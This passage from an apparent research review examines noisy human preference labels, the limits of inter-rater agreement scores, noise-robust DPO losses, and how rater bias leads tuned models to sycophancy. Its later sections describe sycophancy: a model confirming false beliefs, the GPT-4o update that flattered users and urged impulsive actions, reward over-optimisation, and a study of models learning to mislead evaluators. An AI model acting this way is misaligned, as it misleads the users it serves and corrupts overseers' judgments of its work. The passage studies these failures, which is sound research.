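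Human errors on close pairs are probably more like guesses than reversals. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label validation pairs, it agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest preferences, but on only 54.4% of pairs with a preference gap near zero. Raters would do as much harm as in Wu's experiment only if they were usually wrong about the same kind of pair, for example because they shared a bias.

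Gao and colleagues' results also weaken the case for buying as many cheap labels as possible. They removed the pairs that the gold model scored as close, which was more than half of the data, and the win rate still rose when the errors were of the two kinds that concentrate on close pairs. Filtering did not help against uniform flips, because close pairs had no more errors than the rest. A real developer has no gold model and would have to estimate which pairs are close.

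### Losses that allow for flips

Instead of removing suspect labels, a developer can change the training penalty, or loss, to allow for errors. Let L be the usual penalty for a recorded label and L′ the penalty if the label were reversed. Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)L + eL′

With e at 0.16, the smoothed loss for a single label is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner an 84% chance, a gap of 1.66. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it pushes the model to become more and more confident in a label that may be wrong. DPO with the smoothed loss is called conservative DPO.

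Smoothing limits overconfidence but does not remove the effect of the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to do that by subtracting the reversed penalty:

robust loss = ((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

If the model scores the truly better response 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. With a flip rate of 0.16, the robust loss changes these to 0.08 and 1.55. The average over 84% correct and 16% reversed labels is 0.31, the same as with clean labels. However, each reversed label now pushes the model harder in the wrong direction, so the method needs enough data for the errors to cancel.

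Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by tuning GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO's score of 0.88 is good evidence that training averages out label noise.

This test suited robust DPO because the researchers knew the flip rate and had applied it equally to every pair. They had to guess the flip rate in Anthropic's real labels, and 10% worked best. Robust DPO then improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Robust and conservative DPO both assume that one flip rate below 50% applies to every pair, whether the responses are nearly equal or one ignores the question.

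### When the flip rate varies between pairs

Xu and colleagues kept the flip formula but replaced the single flip rate with a separate rate for each pair, which a small model estimates from features such as the lengths of the responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded label. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training, and if the rate is above 50%, the method treats the label as reversed.

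To test this, they tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on labels they had reversed according to the features of each pair. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with larger differences between the responses. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs:

| Method | UltraFeedback, none reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed | HH_Golden, none reversed | HH_Golden, 40% reversed |
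|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Both losses that use a single flip rate failed almost as badly as ordinary DPO, and on UltraFeedback robust DPO did worse than guessing. As in Wu's targeted test, the reversals were not random within a group, because Xu and colleagues reversed every label whose simulated flip probability passed a threshold. Some recognisable kinds of pair were therefore always labelled wrongly.

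The new method had an advantage in this test because it looked for errors linked to length, and length was one of the features the researchers had used to create the errors. Without artificial errors, it still had the highest accuracy, but its win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, against 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, also found that a correction can fail when errors follow a pattern. They reversed labels in Anthropic's data according to length, so that shorter responses won too often. When they reversed 20% or more, Dr. DPO, another loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap shrinks sharply when the model's parameters are changed slightly. It does not need an estimate of the flip rate, and it was the most accurate method in their tests with both random and length-based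 errors.

Developers can also let raters indicate which labels are uncertain by rating how strongly they prefer one response. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues describe an existing method in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) that sets the target probability at 0.95 for the strongest preference and at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for weaker ones. This is label smoothing with flip rates from 5% to 35%. They object that these numbers are arbitrary, and propose learning from the data how large a reward gap each strength rating represents.

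A more basic problem is that the labels alone cannot show how many are wrong. If 70% of votes favour response A, it may be that everyone prefers A but votes wrongly 30% of the time, or that only 70% prefer A and nobody makes a mistake. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a small set of trusted labels, for instance from expert checks or repeated ratings, and trains a model to estimate each item's flip rates so that the corrected labels match the pattern in the trusted set. The final loss resembles that of robust DPO, but with separate rates for good responses marked bad and bad responses marked good.

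The result depends on what counts as a trusted label. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM, a clear error. In the other example, one response offers practical help and one offers sympathy. Pan and colleagues treat the practical response as truly better and a vote for sympathy as noise. If users want different things, the correction would remove a real preference.

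Estimates of noise in public datasets need similar caution. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that looks for suspicious labels, which flagged 39% of samples in Anthropic's data, 48% in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 4% in the first HelpSteer. The figure for Anthropic's data is too high to be the share of preferences that are wrong through random error. If 39% were wrong, even a perfect model could match only 61% of the labels, but Wu's DeBERTa model matched about 67%. The tool treated each response as a separate sample, so it may have flagged good responses that lost to better ones.

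### Why artificial flips may understate real error

Researchers who reverse labels on purpose usually start with data that already contain errors. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in Anthropic's data were wrong before he changed any. If the true figure is 15%, reversing a random 30% of all labels brings the total error rate to 36%. In one sense, the models are more robust than the stated flip rates suggest. But these experiments measure only the harm from added errors. The original errors already affect the baseline model, and how good it would have been without them is unknown.

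Artificial flips are also usually independent of each other and of the text. Real raters may share errors, such as missing the same false claim, and adding more raters or more pairs would not cancel those errors. Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error separately and left mixtures for later work, although real data probably contain several kinds at once.

Tuning may also make small errors in a reward model more harmful. Wu's best-of-N test chose among at most 64 responses. Reinforcement learning updates the policy many times and can steer it towards responses that the reward model overrates. A 4.5-point loss of accuracy on ordinary test pairs does not show how the reward model will score those responses.

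Finally, experiments that artificially flip training labels normally leave the test labels unchanged, so the damage shows up in the test results. Real errors can appear in both sets of labels. If the same raters label both sets and all overlook the same kind of mistake, a reward model that has learned not to penalize that mistake will score higher on the test.

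## What a kappa above 0.7 guarantees

The four views of disagreement first differ over what a high kappa shows. Someone who blames rater error will take a kappa above 0.7 as a sign that clearer guidelines and better raters have worked. Someone who thinks tastes differ will ask whether the developer removed raters with other tastes. Someone who doubts that people have settled preferences will suspect that the raters all relied on the same cue, such as length. A developer who relies on training to average out errors needs to know whether those errors are random, which kappa does not measure.

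Suppose two raters independently judge a random sample of preference pairs, no verdicts are discarded, and kappa is 0.75. With balanced labels, the raters agreed on 87.5% of the pairs, so another person from the same pool, using the same guidelines on similar pairs, would usually choose the same response. Agreement this high is also evidence against large differences in taste among these raters. If the pool were split 70 to 30 on every pair, two of its members would agree only 58% of the time, for a kappa of 0.16.

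Many published figures come from filtered ratings, however, and even an unfiltered kappa is no evidence that the raters' shared choice was right.

### High agreement from random ratings

If five raters toss a coin for each preference pair instead of reading it, at least three of their verdicts must match, because there are only two options. If the developer then keeps the three closest verdicts on each pair, the published data will show perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, although the labels contain no information about the responses.

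The effect is smaller with fewer raters. With three, there is no verdict to discard and kappa stays at 0. Four raters flipping coins split evenly on 37.5% of pairs, and discarding one verdict from those pairs still leaves a two-to-one split, so kappa is 0.50. A wider scale also reduces the effect, because random scores rarely match exactly, but weighted kappa gives credit for near matches. The table shows the kappa that random ratings would reach under several rules. The values for the five-point scale are quadratic-weighted and assume that raters use every score equally often.

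| Scale | Raters and filtering rule | Kappa from random ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Three raters, all verdicts kept | 0 |
| Two options | Four raters, closest three kept | 0.50 |
| Two options | Five raters, closest three kept | 1.00 |
| 0 to 4 | Three raters, items dropped if scores differ by more than two points | 0.50 |
| 0 to 4 | Three raters, two more if scores differ by more than two points, closest three kept | 0.67 |
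| 0 to 4 | Five raters, closest three kept | 0.82 |

The rule that gives 0.67 is the one NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2, though HelpSteer2's actual ratings agreed more than random scores would. Wang and colleagues used an average of 3.41 raters per response, which implies that about a fifth of responses needed the two extra raters, compared with 48% for random scores. The raw kappa was also well above zero. But after this kind of filtering, chance no longer produces a kappa of zero, so a reader cannot judge 0.7 by the usual scale. A developer could find the new chance level by shuffling the raw ratings across items, applying the same filter and recalculating kappa.

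A second set of ratings that wasn't used in the filtering gives a better test of whether the filtered labels are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev had such a set because their students judged every item in two formats. Dropping the items with large disagreements raised kappa for the paired choices from 0.43 to 0.72. On random scores, the same rule would have raised it from 0 to 0.50. But agreement between a student's labels in the two formats hardly improved. Weighted kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.59, and the share of identical preferences rose from 60% to 62%. This agreement should have improved more if filtering had removed mostly careless labels, although it could never be perfect if the two formats measure slightly different things.

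When raters are free to skip items, they can also influence which items are used to measure agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* allowed skipping, and somewhat under 10% of its pairs had fewer than three usable verdicts because raters skipped them or answered "Neither response is valid". In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three people labelling the emotions in text passages gave a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 passages. On the passages that person chose to label, agreement between the other two rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on a score that averages over the emotions. It rose because the third person had tended to pick passages on which the other two already agreed.

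### Raters who make the same mistake

Ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. In an extreme example from Tiwari, the AI judge Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of responses. Its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average human rating and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

People can share mistakes too, for instance if they all trust a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying the tone of AI responses. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then checked the responses for seven kinds of error, including factual ones.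 The researchers carefully checked about 60 responses in each style themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out responses that refused the request. Even if every error the crowd workers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of those in assertive ones. They marked the most errors in the cautious responses, which had the fewest. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious responses had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

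The evidence that crowd workers missed most errors is stronger than the evidence about tone. With about 60 responses per style, the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

The crowd workers who missed errors were probably paying attention. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one of the two responses sometimes answered a completely different prompt, and crowd workers rated it lower than the other more than 97% of the time. But checking facts takes longer than noticing that a response is off topic. Workers earned 60 pence per pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both responses for every kind of error.

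Crowd workers also shared a bias. They marked the off-topic responses as containing more factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

In that earlier experiment, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. AC1 tends to be high when one label is rare, and raters who miss errors make the "error" label rarer. Kappa would also be high if raters had to choose the better response and both preferred the confident one whenever they missed its mistake. Such a preference is plausible because assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, though better responses may simply sound more assured.

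Not every study finds that tone matters. In *But it sounded confident*, which tested medical advice from a chatbot, participants often recognised wrong advice, and tone had little effect on their judgments. But they tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, so the study was a weak test of how people judge answers that sound hesitant.

### Crowd workers and experts

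If raters share a mistake, a second group with different training might not make it. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups who rated MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts. The groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. If every pair has a better response, one group was wrong whenever they chose opposite winners, even though its raters agreed.

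Random error could produce the same result even if crowd workers and experts did not differ. Suppose nobody chose a tie and each of the four raters independently picked the wrong response 18% of the time. The two groups would then choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. The finding is therefore better evidence that two raters can agree on the wrong response than that experts and crowd workers want different things.

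The harm depends on how a developer uses the labels. Both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because opposite verdicts on individual pairs largely cancelled out. Jha estimates that switching groups would change at least one model's position in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so wrong verdicts cancel out in its training only if they are unrelated to features it can detect.

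Ratings of emotional support show more systematic differences between crowd workers and experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between the two groups, with crowd workers giving higher average scores on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Raising every score equally would not affect a comparison between two responses, but being especially generous to responses that only sounded caring would.

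Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked whether people notice when an assistant simply agrees with a distressed user's account of events or moral judgment of others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public, about three per response, marked several kinds of behaviour in the responses. Both trained raters saw this kind of agreement with the user in 30 cases, and the majority of the public raters noticed it in 18 of them. The public rated the three styles almost equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, although the model took the user's side more often when answering as a friend.

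The reliability of one public rater's score for this behaviour was only 0.08, and even the trained raters reached a kappa of 0.40, so this is not an example of high agreement on a wrong answer. A developer who measured agreement would have seen that something was wrong, but that is because raters were asked about the behaviour directly. Most helpfulness ratings are collected without such a question.

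### When disagreement has a pattern

Training mostly averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones, and kappa does not show which kind a dataset contains. If two raters disagree on 15% of balanced preference pairs, kappa is 0.70 whether both occasionally make random mistakes or one of them sometimes picks the longer response when the shorter one is better.

Reidsma and Carletta tested the effect of such patterns with simulated data, for which they knew the correct labels. Each of 3,000 items had one of five labels and a feature with five possible values. The feature predicted the label weakly in some runs and strongly in others. They then added errors like those human raters make, creating 200 versions of the labels with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items with imperfect labels and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the imperfect labels and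 the correct ones.

Random errors had little effect on the network, even at very low kappas. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the imperfect ones, so an ordinary test, which uses the imperfect labels, would have underestimated its accuracy.

In another set of runs, the simulated raters overused the least common label. The network learned the same error, so below a certain kappa it scored misleadingly high when tested against labels that also contained it. When the relationship between the feature and the correct label was very strong, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it already happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, which researchers usually tolerate. When it was weak, this could happen even above 0.80.

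A cut-off of 0.7 could therefore reject usable data with random errors and accept data whose errors follow a harmful pattern. The exact turning points apply only to this simulation, which used one simple feature, one kind of bias and no preference pairs. But the result for weak relationships is a particular concern for helpfulness, because the differences that matter may be subtle, while a model can easily detect length and formatting.

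Reidsma and Carletta suggest examining only the items on which two raters disagree. If the disagreements have no pattern, one rater's label on these items should not help predict the other's. This test needs more than two labels, because when raters choose between A and B, a rater who disagrees with a vote for A must have voted for B, and one label always predicts the other. For preference pairs, an analyst can instead check whether one rater keeps choosing the longer response in the disputed pairs.

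### Guidelines that make the question easier

A developer can also raise kappa by asking raters to judge something easier than helpfulness, such as length or the number of headings. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do the same because hurried raters fall back on superficial rules. Experts with similar backgrounds can also agree closely while sharing a blind spot.

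Even sensible guidelines change what people measure. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from two groups of raters. One group first checked the responses for a list of errors, while the other judged quality by whatever criteria they thought important. The checklist group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error.

HelpSteer2 may show a similar narrowing. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity scores fell from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues welcome this because a reward model trained on these scores should not learn that longer is better. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, which they attribute to nearly all the newer responses being coherent, so that correctness mattered more. Averaging three raters' scores may also have strengthened this correlation by removing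 noise. Still, at 0.94 the two scores share almost 90% of their variance, so the high kappa for helpfulness largely reflects agreement about correctness. It is weaker evidence that raters agree on whether a correct answer gives a particular user the right amount of detail.

A narrower question is sometimes appropriate. For example, a developer who mainly wants fewer false answers should ask raters about factual accuracy. But it is a mistake to report their agreement on accuracy as agreement on helpfulness.

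### The case for a minimum kappa

People who use thresholds can accept all these objections and reply that a low kappa is still a cheap warning. Two people can label a few hundred items first, and if they hardly agree, the developer can find out why before paying for the remaining labels.

*COBIAS* (2024), a study of bias benchmarks, asked three raters to verify places where context could be added to a sentence. Their kappa was −0.08, and one of them had answered "yes" 95.8% of the time. Interviews suggested that this rater cared only whether the wording was correct, while the other two wanted specific kinds of information. The low kappa reflected a real difference in how the raters understood the task. New raters with a similar calibration process reached a kappa of 0.71, which showed that they shared an interpretation but not that it was the best one.

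Agreement is also somewhat related to how carefully raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read AI responses before choosing between them. Those who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text. Those who had gone back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree, which the researchers interpret as indecision. Low agreement may therefore be a sign of skimming or of a difficult choice, which need different remedies.

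A low kappa is most useful as a warning when the labels are balanced, the sample is large, and people with the same information should reach the same answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error. When one label is rare, kappa can be misleadingly low even if raters agree on most items, especially in a small sample. This is called the prevalence effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that with 100 texts and few positive labels, changing a single label can shift Krippendorff's alpha dramatically.

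Low agreement on helpfulness can also mean that the responses are about equally helpful or that users want different things. Rewriting the guidelines until kappa rises would then hide these causes. A low kappa is therefore a better reason to investigate than to reject data automatically. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this approach for labels from language models, with human review or a redesign of the task when kappa falls below 0.4. A high kappa doesn't rule out the problems described here, because none of them necessarily lowers it.

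### What to report beside a kappa

Many papers leave out the information that readers need to interpret the figure. James cites a review of 591 language datasets which found that papers often report kappa without accounting for unbalanced labels, sample size or the raters' expertise. He also describes a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs with a replication, in which a new group of raters repeats the task and the researchers compare the results. For helpfulness ratings, a useful report would include:

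- Kappa and percent agreement before any filtering, the rule for each later step, and the number of ratings and items it removed. If the main figure comes from filtered data, readers also need the value that shuffled ratings reach under the same rule.
- The exact statistic and weights, the treatment of ties, how often raters used each label, and whether the figure describes one rater or an average of several.
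- The number of items and a confidence interval. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends recalculating the figure on many random resamples of the items. If items belong together, such as several responses to one prompt, the analyst should resample whole groups.
- Who the raters were, how the developer chose and trained them, what they were paid, how long they spent, and the full instructions. Jha adds that a claim that an AI judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete without the group of people it agreed with.
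- A check against something other than the raters' own agreement, such as careful fact-checking of a random sample, with examples of the cases that remained ambiguous.
- Where the disagreements fall, for instance whether raters split more often over long responses or over one kind of prompt.
- Every individual rating, with an anonymous code for each rater. Without these codes, nobody can later find out whether a dissenting vote came from a careless person or from someone who consistently wanted shorter answers.

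## How rater bias reaches the behaviour of the fine-tuned model

The four views of disagreement also differ on whether faults in the ratings still matter after a developer tunes a model on them. Random errors largely average out, but a preference shared by many raters remains. Collecting more ratings only makes the reward model's estimate of that preference more precise, and tuning then moves the model towards responses that fit the preference.

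The most closely studied example of rater bias affecting a fine-tuned model is sycophancy, where an assistant tells users what they want to hear, for instance by confirming a false belief.

### A slight preference for agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of a model's possible responses agree with it. On other qualities, such as clarity and detail, a quarter of the responses are poor, half are fair and a quarter are good. The reward model gives these 0, 1 and 2 points. Raters mostly overlook the false belief, and between two responses that are otherwise equally good, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing with the user adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to a response's score.

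The developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose also that agreeing with the false belief really makes a response worse by one point:

| Responses to choose from | Winner is good on other qualities | Winner agrees with the user | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 68% | 67% | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 99% | 89% | 2.17 | 1.10 |
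| 64 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 2.20 | 1.00 |

In this example, raters favour agreement with the user only when responses are otherwise equal. But among 64 responses there is almost always one that is good and agrees with the user, and that one is chosen. If raters had picked at random between otherwise equal responses, agreement would have given a response no advantage, and the share of chosen responses that agree with the user would have stayed at 50%.

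Between 16 and 64 responses, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, an effect researchers call reward over-optimisation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises the main work on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that tuning against an imperfect reward model can lower true performance, and derived scaling laws for the effect. Rafailov and colleagues later found related problems in methods without a separate reward model.

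The example exaggerates the effect because whole-point grades produce many ties. If the other qualities varied continuously, with a standard deviation of one point, about 62% of the winners among 64 responses would agree with the user. Reinforcement learning can also enlarge the preference. In the standard theory, it multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), where β is the penalty weight. This raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 55% when β is 1, and to 88% when β is 0.1.

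### When tuning increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and measure a model's sycophancy by how often its responses agree. Let t be the optimisation pressure, which is 1/β. For one prompt, let M_agree be the average of exp(t × reward) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over the responses that correct the user. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the ideal tuned policy agrees with probability

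p × M_agree / (p × M_agree + (1 − p) × M_correct)

Tuning therefore increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, tuning will not make it agree, whatever the rewards.

Weak pressure increases the share of whichever group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the highest rewards in each group matter most, and the result can reverse. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1 point, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and at a pressure of 0.1 its share rises from 50% to 51%. At a pressure of 1, its share falls to 15% because the few corrections that earn 5 points are favoured much more strongly.

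Shapira and colleagues then related the average rewards to raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they considered the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the average of these log odds equals the average reward for agreeing responses minus the average reward for correcting ones. Under these conditions, weak tuning increases sycophancy on a prompt when the average log odds are positive. If the preferences do not fit the formula, the difference in rewards can have the opposite sign to the average log odds.

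### Why a majority for agreement is not sufficient

Even when raters usually prefer responses that agree with the user, the average reward can favour correction. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 80% of the agreeing responses are polite, and raters prefer them to a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% are so crude that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56% of the comparisons. The log odds are 0.85 for the polite responses and −4.60 for the crude ones, so the average is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24. The average reward therefore favours correction, because the log odds for the crude responses are low enough to outweigh the positive log odds for the polite ones.

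This offers little reassurance about stronger tuning. At a pressure of 1, agreement in the same example rises from 50% to 65%, because tuning shifts probability from the crude responses to the polite ones. A developer would need to know how the rewards are spread within each group, as well as how often agreeing responses win.

To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

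penalty = (1/t) × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the example with 55% of votes for agreement, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the extra reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected reward gives the policy closest to the ordinary tuned one among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. Any sycophancy already in the starting model remains. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

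Their experiments tested the condition on questions where a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses supporting the user had the higher average reward.

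The team next sampled responses from another model and used a reward model to pick the best. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the average reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This supports the theory only modestly, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

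The 30% to 40% figure is a rough estimate. Instructions to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style, and the reward models could have given higher scores for the style itself. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

### Whether raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the main early evidence from human choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured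 truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was about as slight as in the worked example.

Sharma and colleagues also showed crowd workers two responses to a user with a misconception. One persuasively defended the misconception and the other corrected it with an explanation. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so some may not have known which response was right.

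*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Meta, gives reasons to doubt that this preference explains much. The team used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

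| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Arena preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable responses is weak and confined to particular combinations of users, claims and instructions.

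A weak preference among raters can still affect the fine-tuned model. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of pairs in both Anthropic's data and Arena, more than the 55% in the worked example. Part of that preference was for correct agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones may learn to reward agreement in general. They did not train models on the datasets, so their results do not show how much of the preference would carry over to a fine-tuned model.

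### Sycophancy from other sources

Human ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions across five families, ranging from base models to released assistants. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their correct answers after a plain objection from the user, while every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did.

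Some of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Preference ratings therefore cannot be the only cause of giving way, although the examples may have come from models already tuned on preferences.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because judges using them were likely to favour sycophantic responses. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for supportiveness penalised responses that challenge the user's position. They then tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide favouring the opposite value.

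After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests with the first kind of guide and 36.9% with the second. The gap grew during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that tuning can amplify a judge's preference for agreement, but it doesn't show how often ordinary scoring guides contain such a preference.

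In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper without experiments, Cheng argues that more preference data cannot remove sycophancy. Cheng proposes a more general change, in which developers ask what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. The argument rests partly on the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained on written principles, is less sycophantic than other models. But Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it. Asking about errors would also help little when raters miss them, as the crowd workers did when they checked assertive responses.

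### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product involved user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

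The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and others, including changes to memory, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

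Unlike paid raters, users who click thumbs-up are judging an answer to their own question, often see only one response, follow no guidelines, and choose whether to vote. Someone who has just asked for support may reward an answer that an outside rater would find too flattering. The incident is therefore good evidence that feedback can favour agreement in practice, but weak evidence about professional raters. OpenAI did not say how much its main reward signal depended on professional raters' judgments.

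OpenAI's pre-release checks relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

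### When wrong answers become more convincing

Raters can also reward a response for seeming correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of tuning a model on that kind of approval. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

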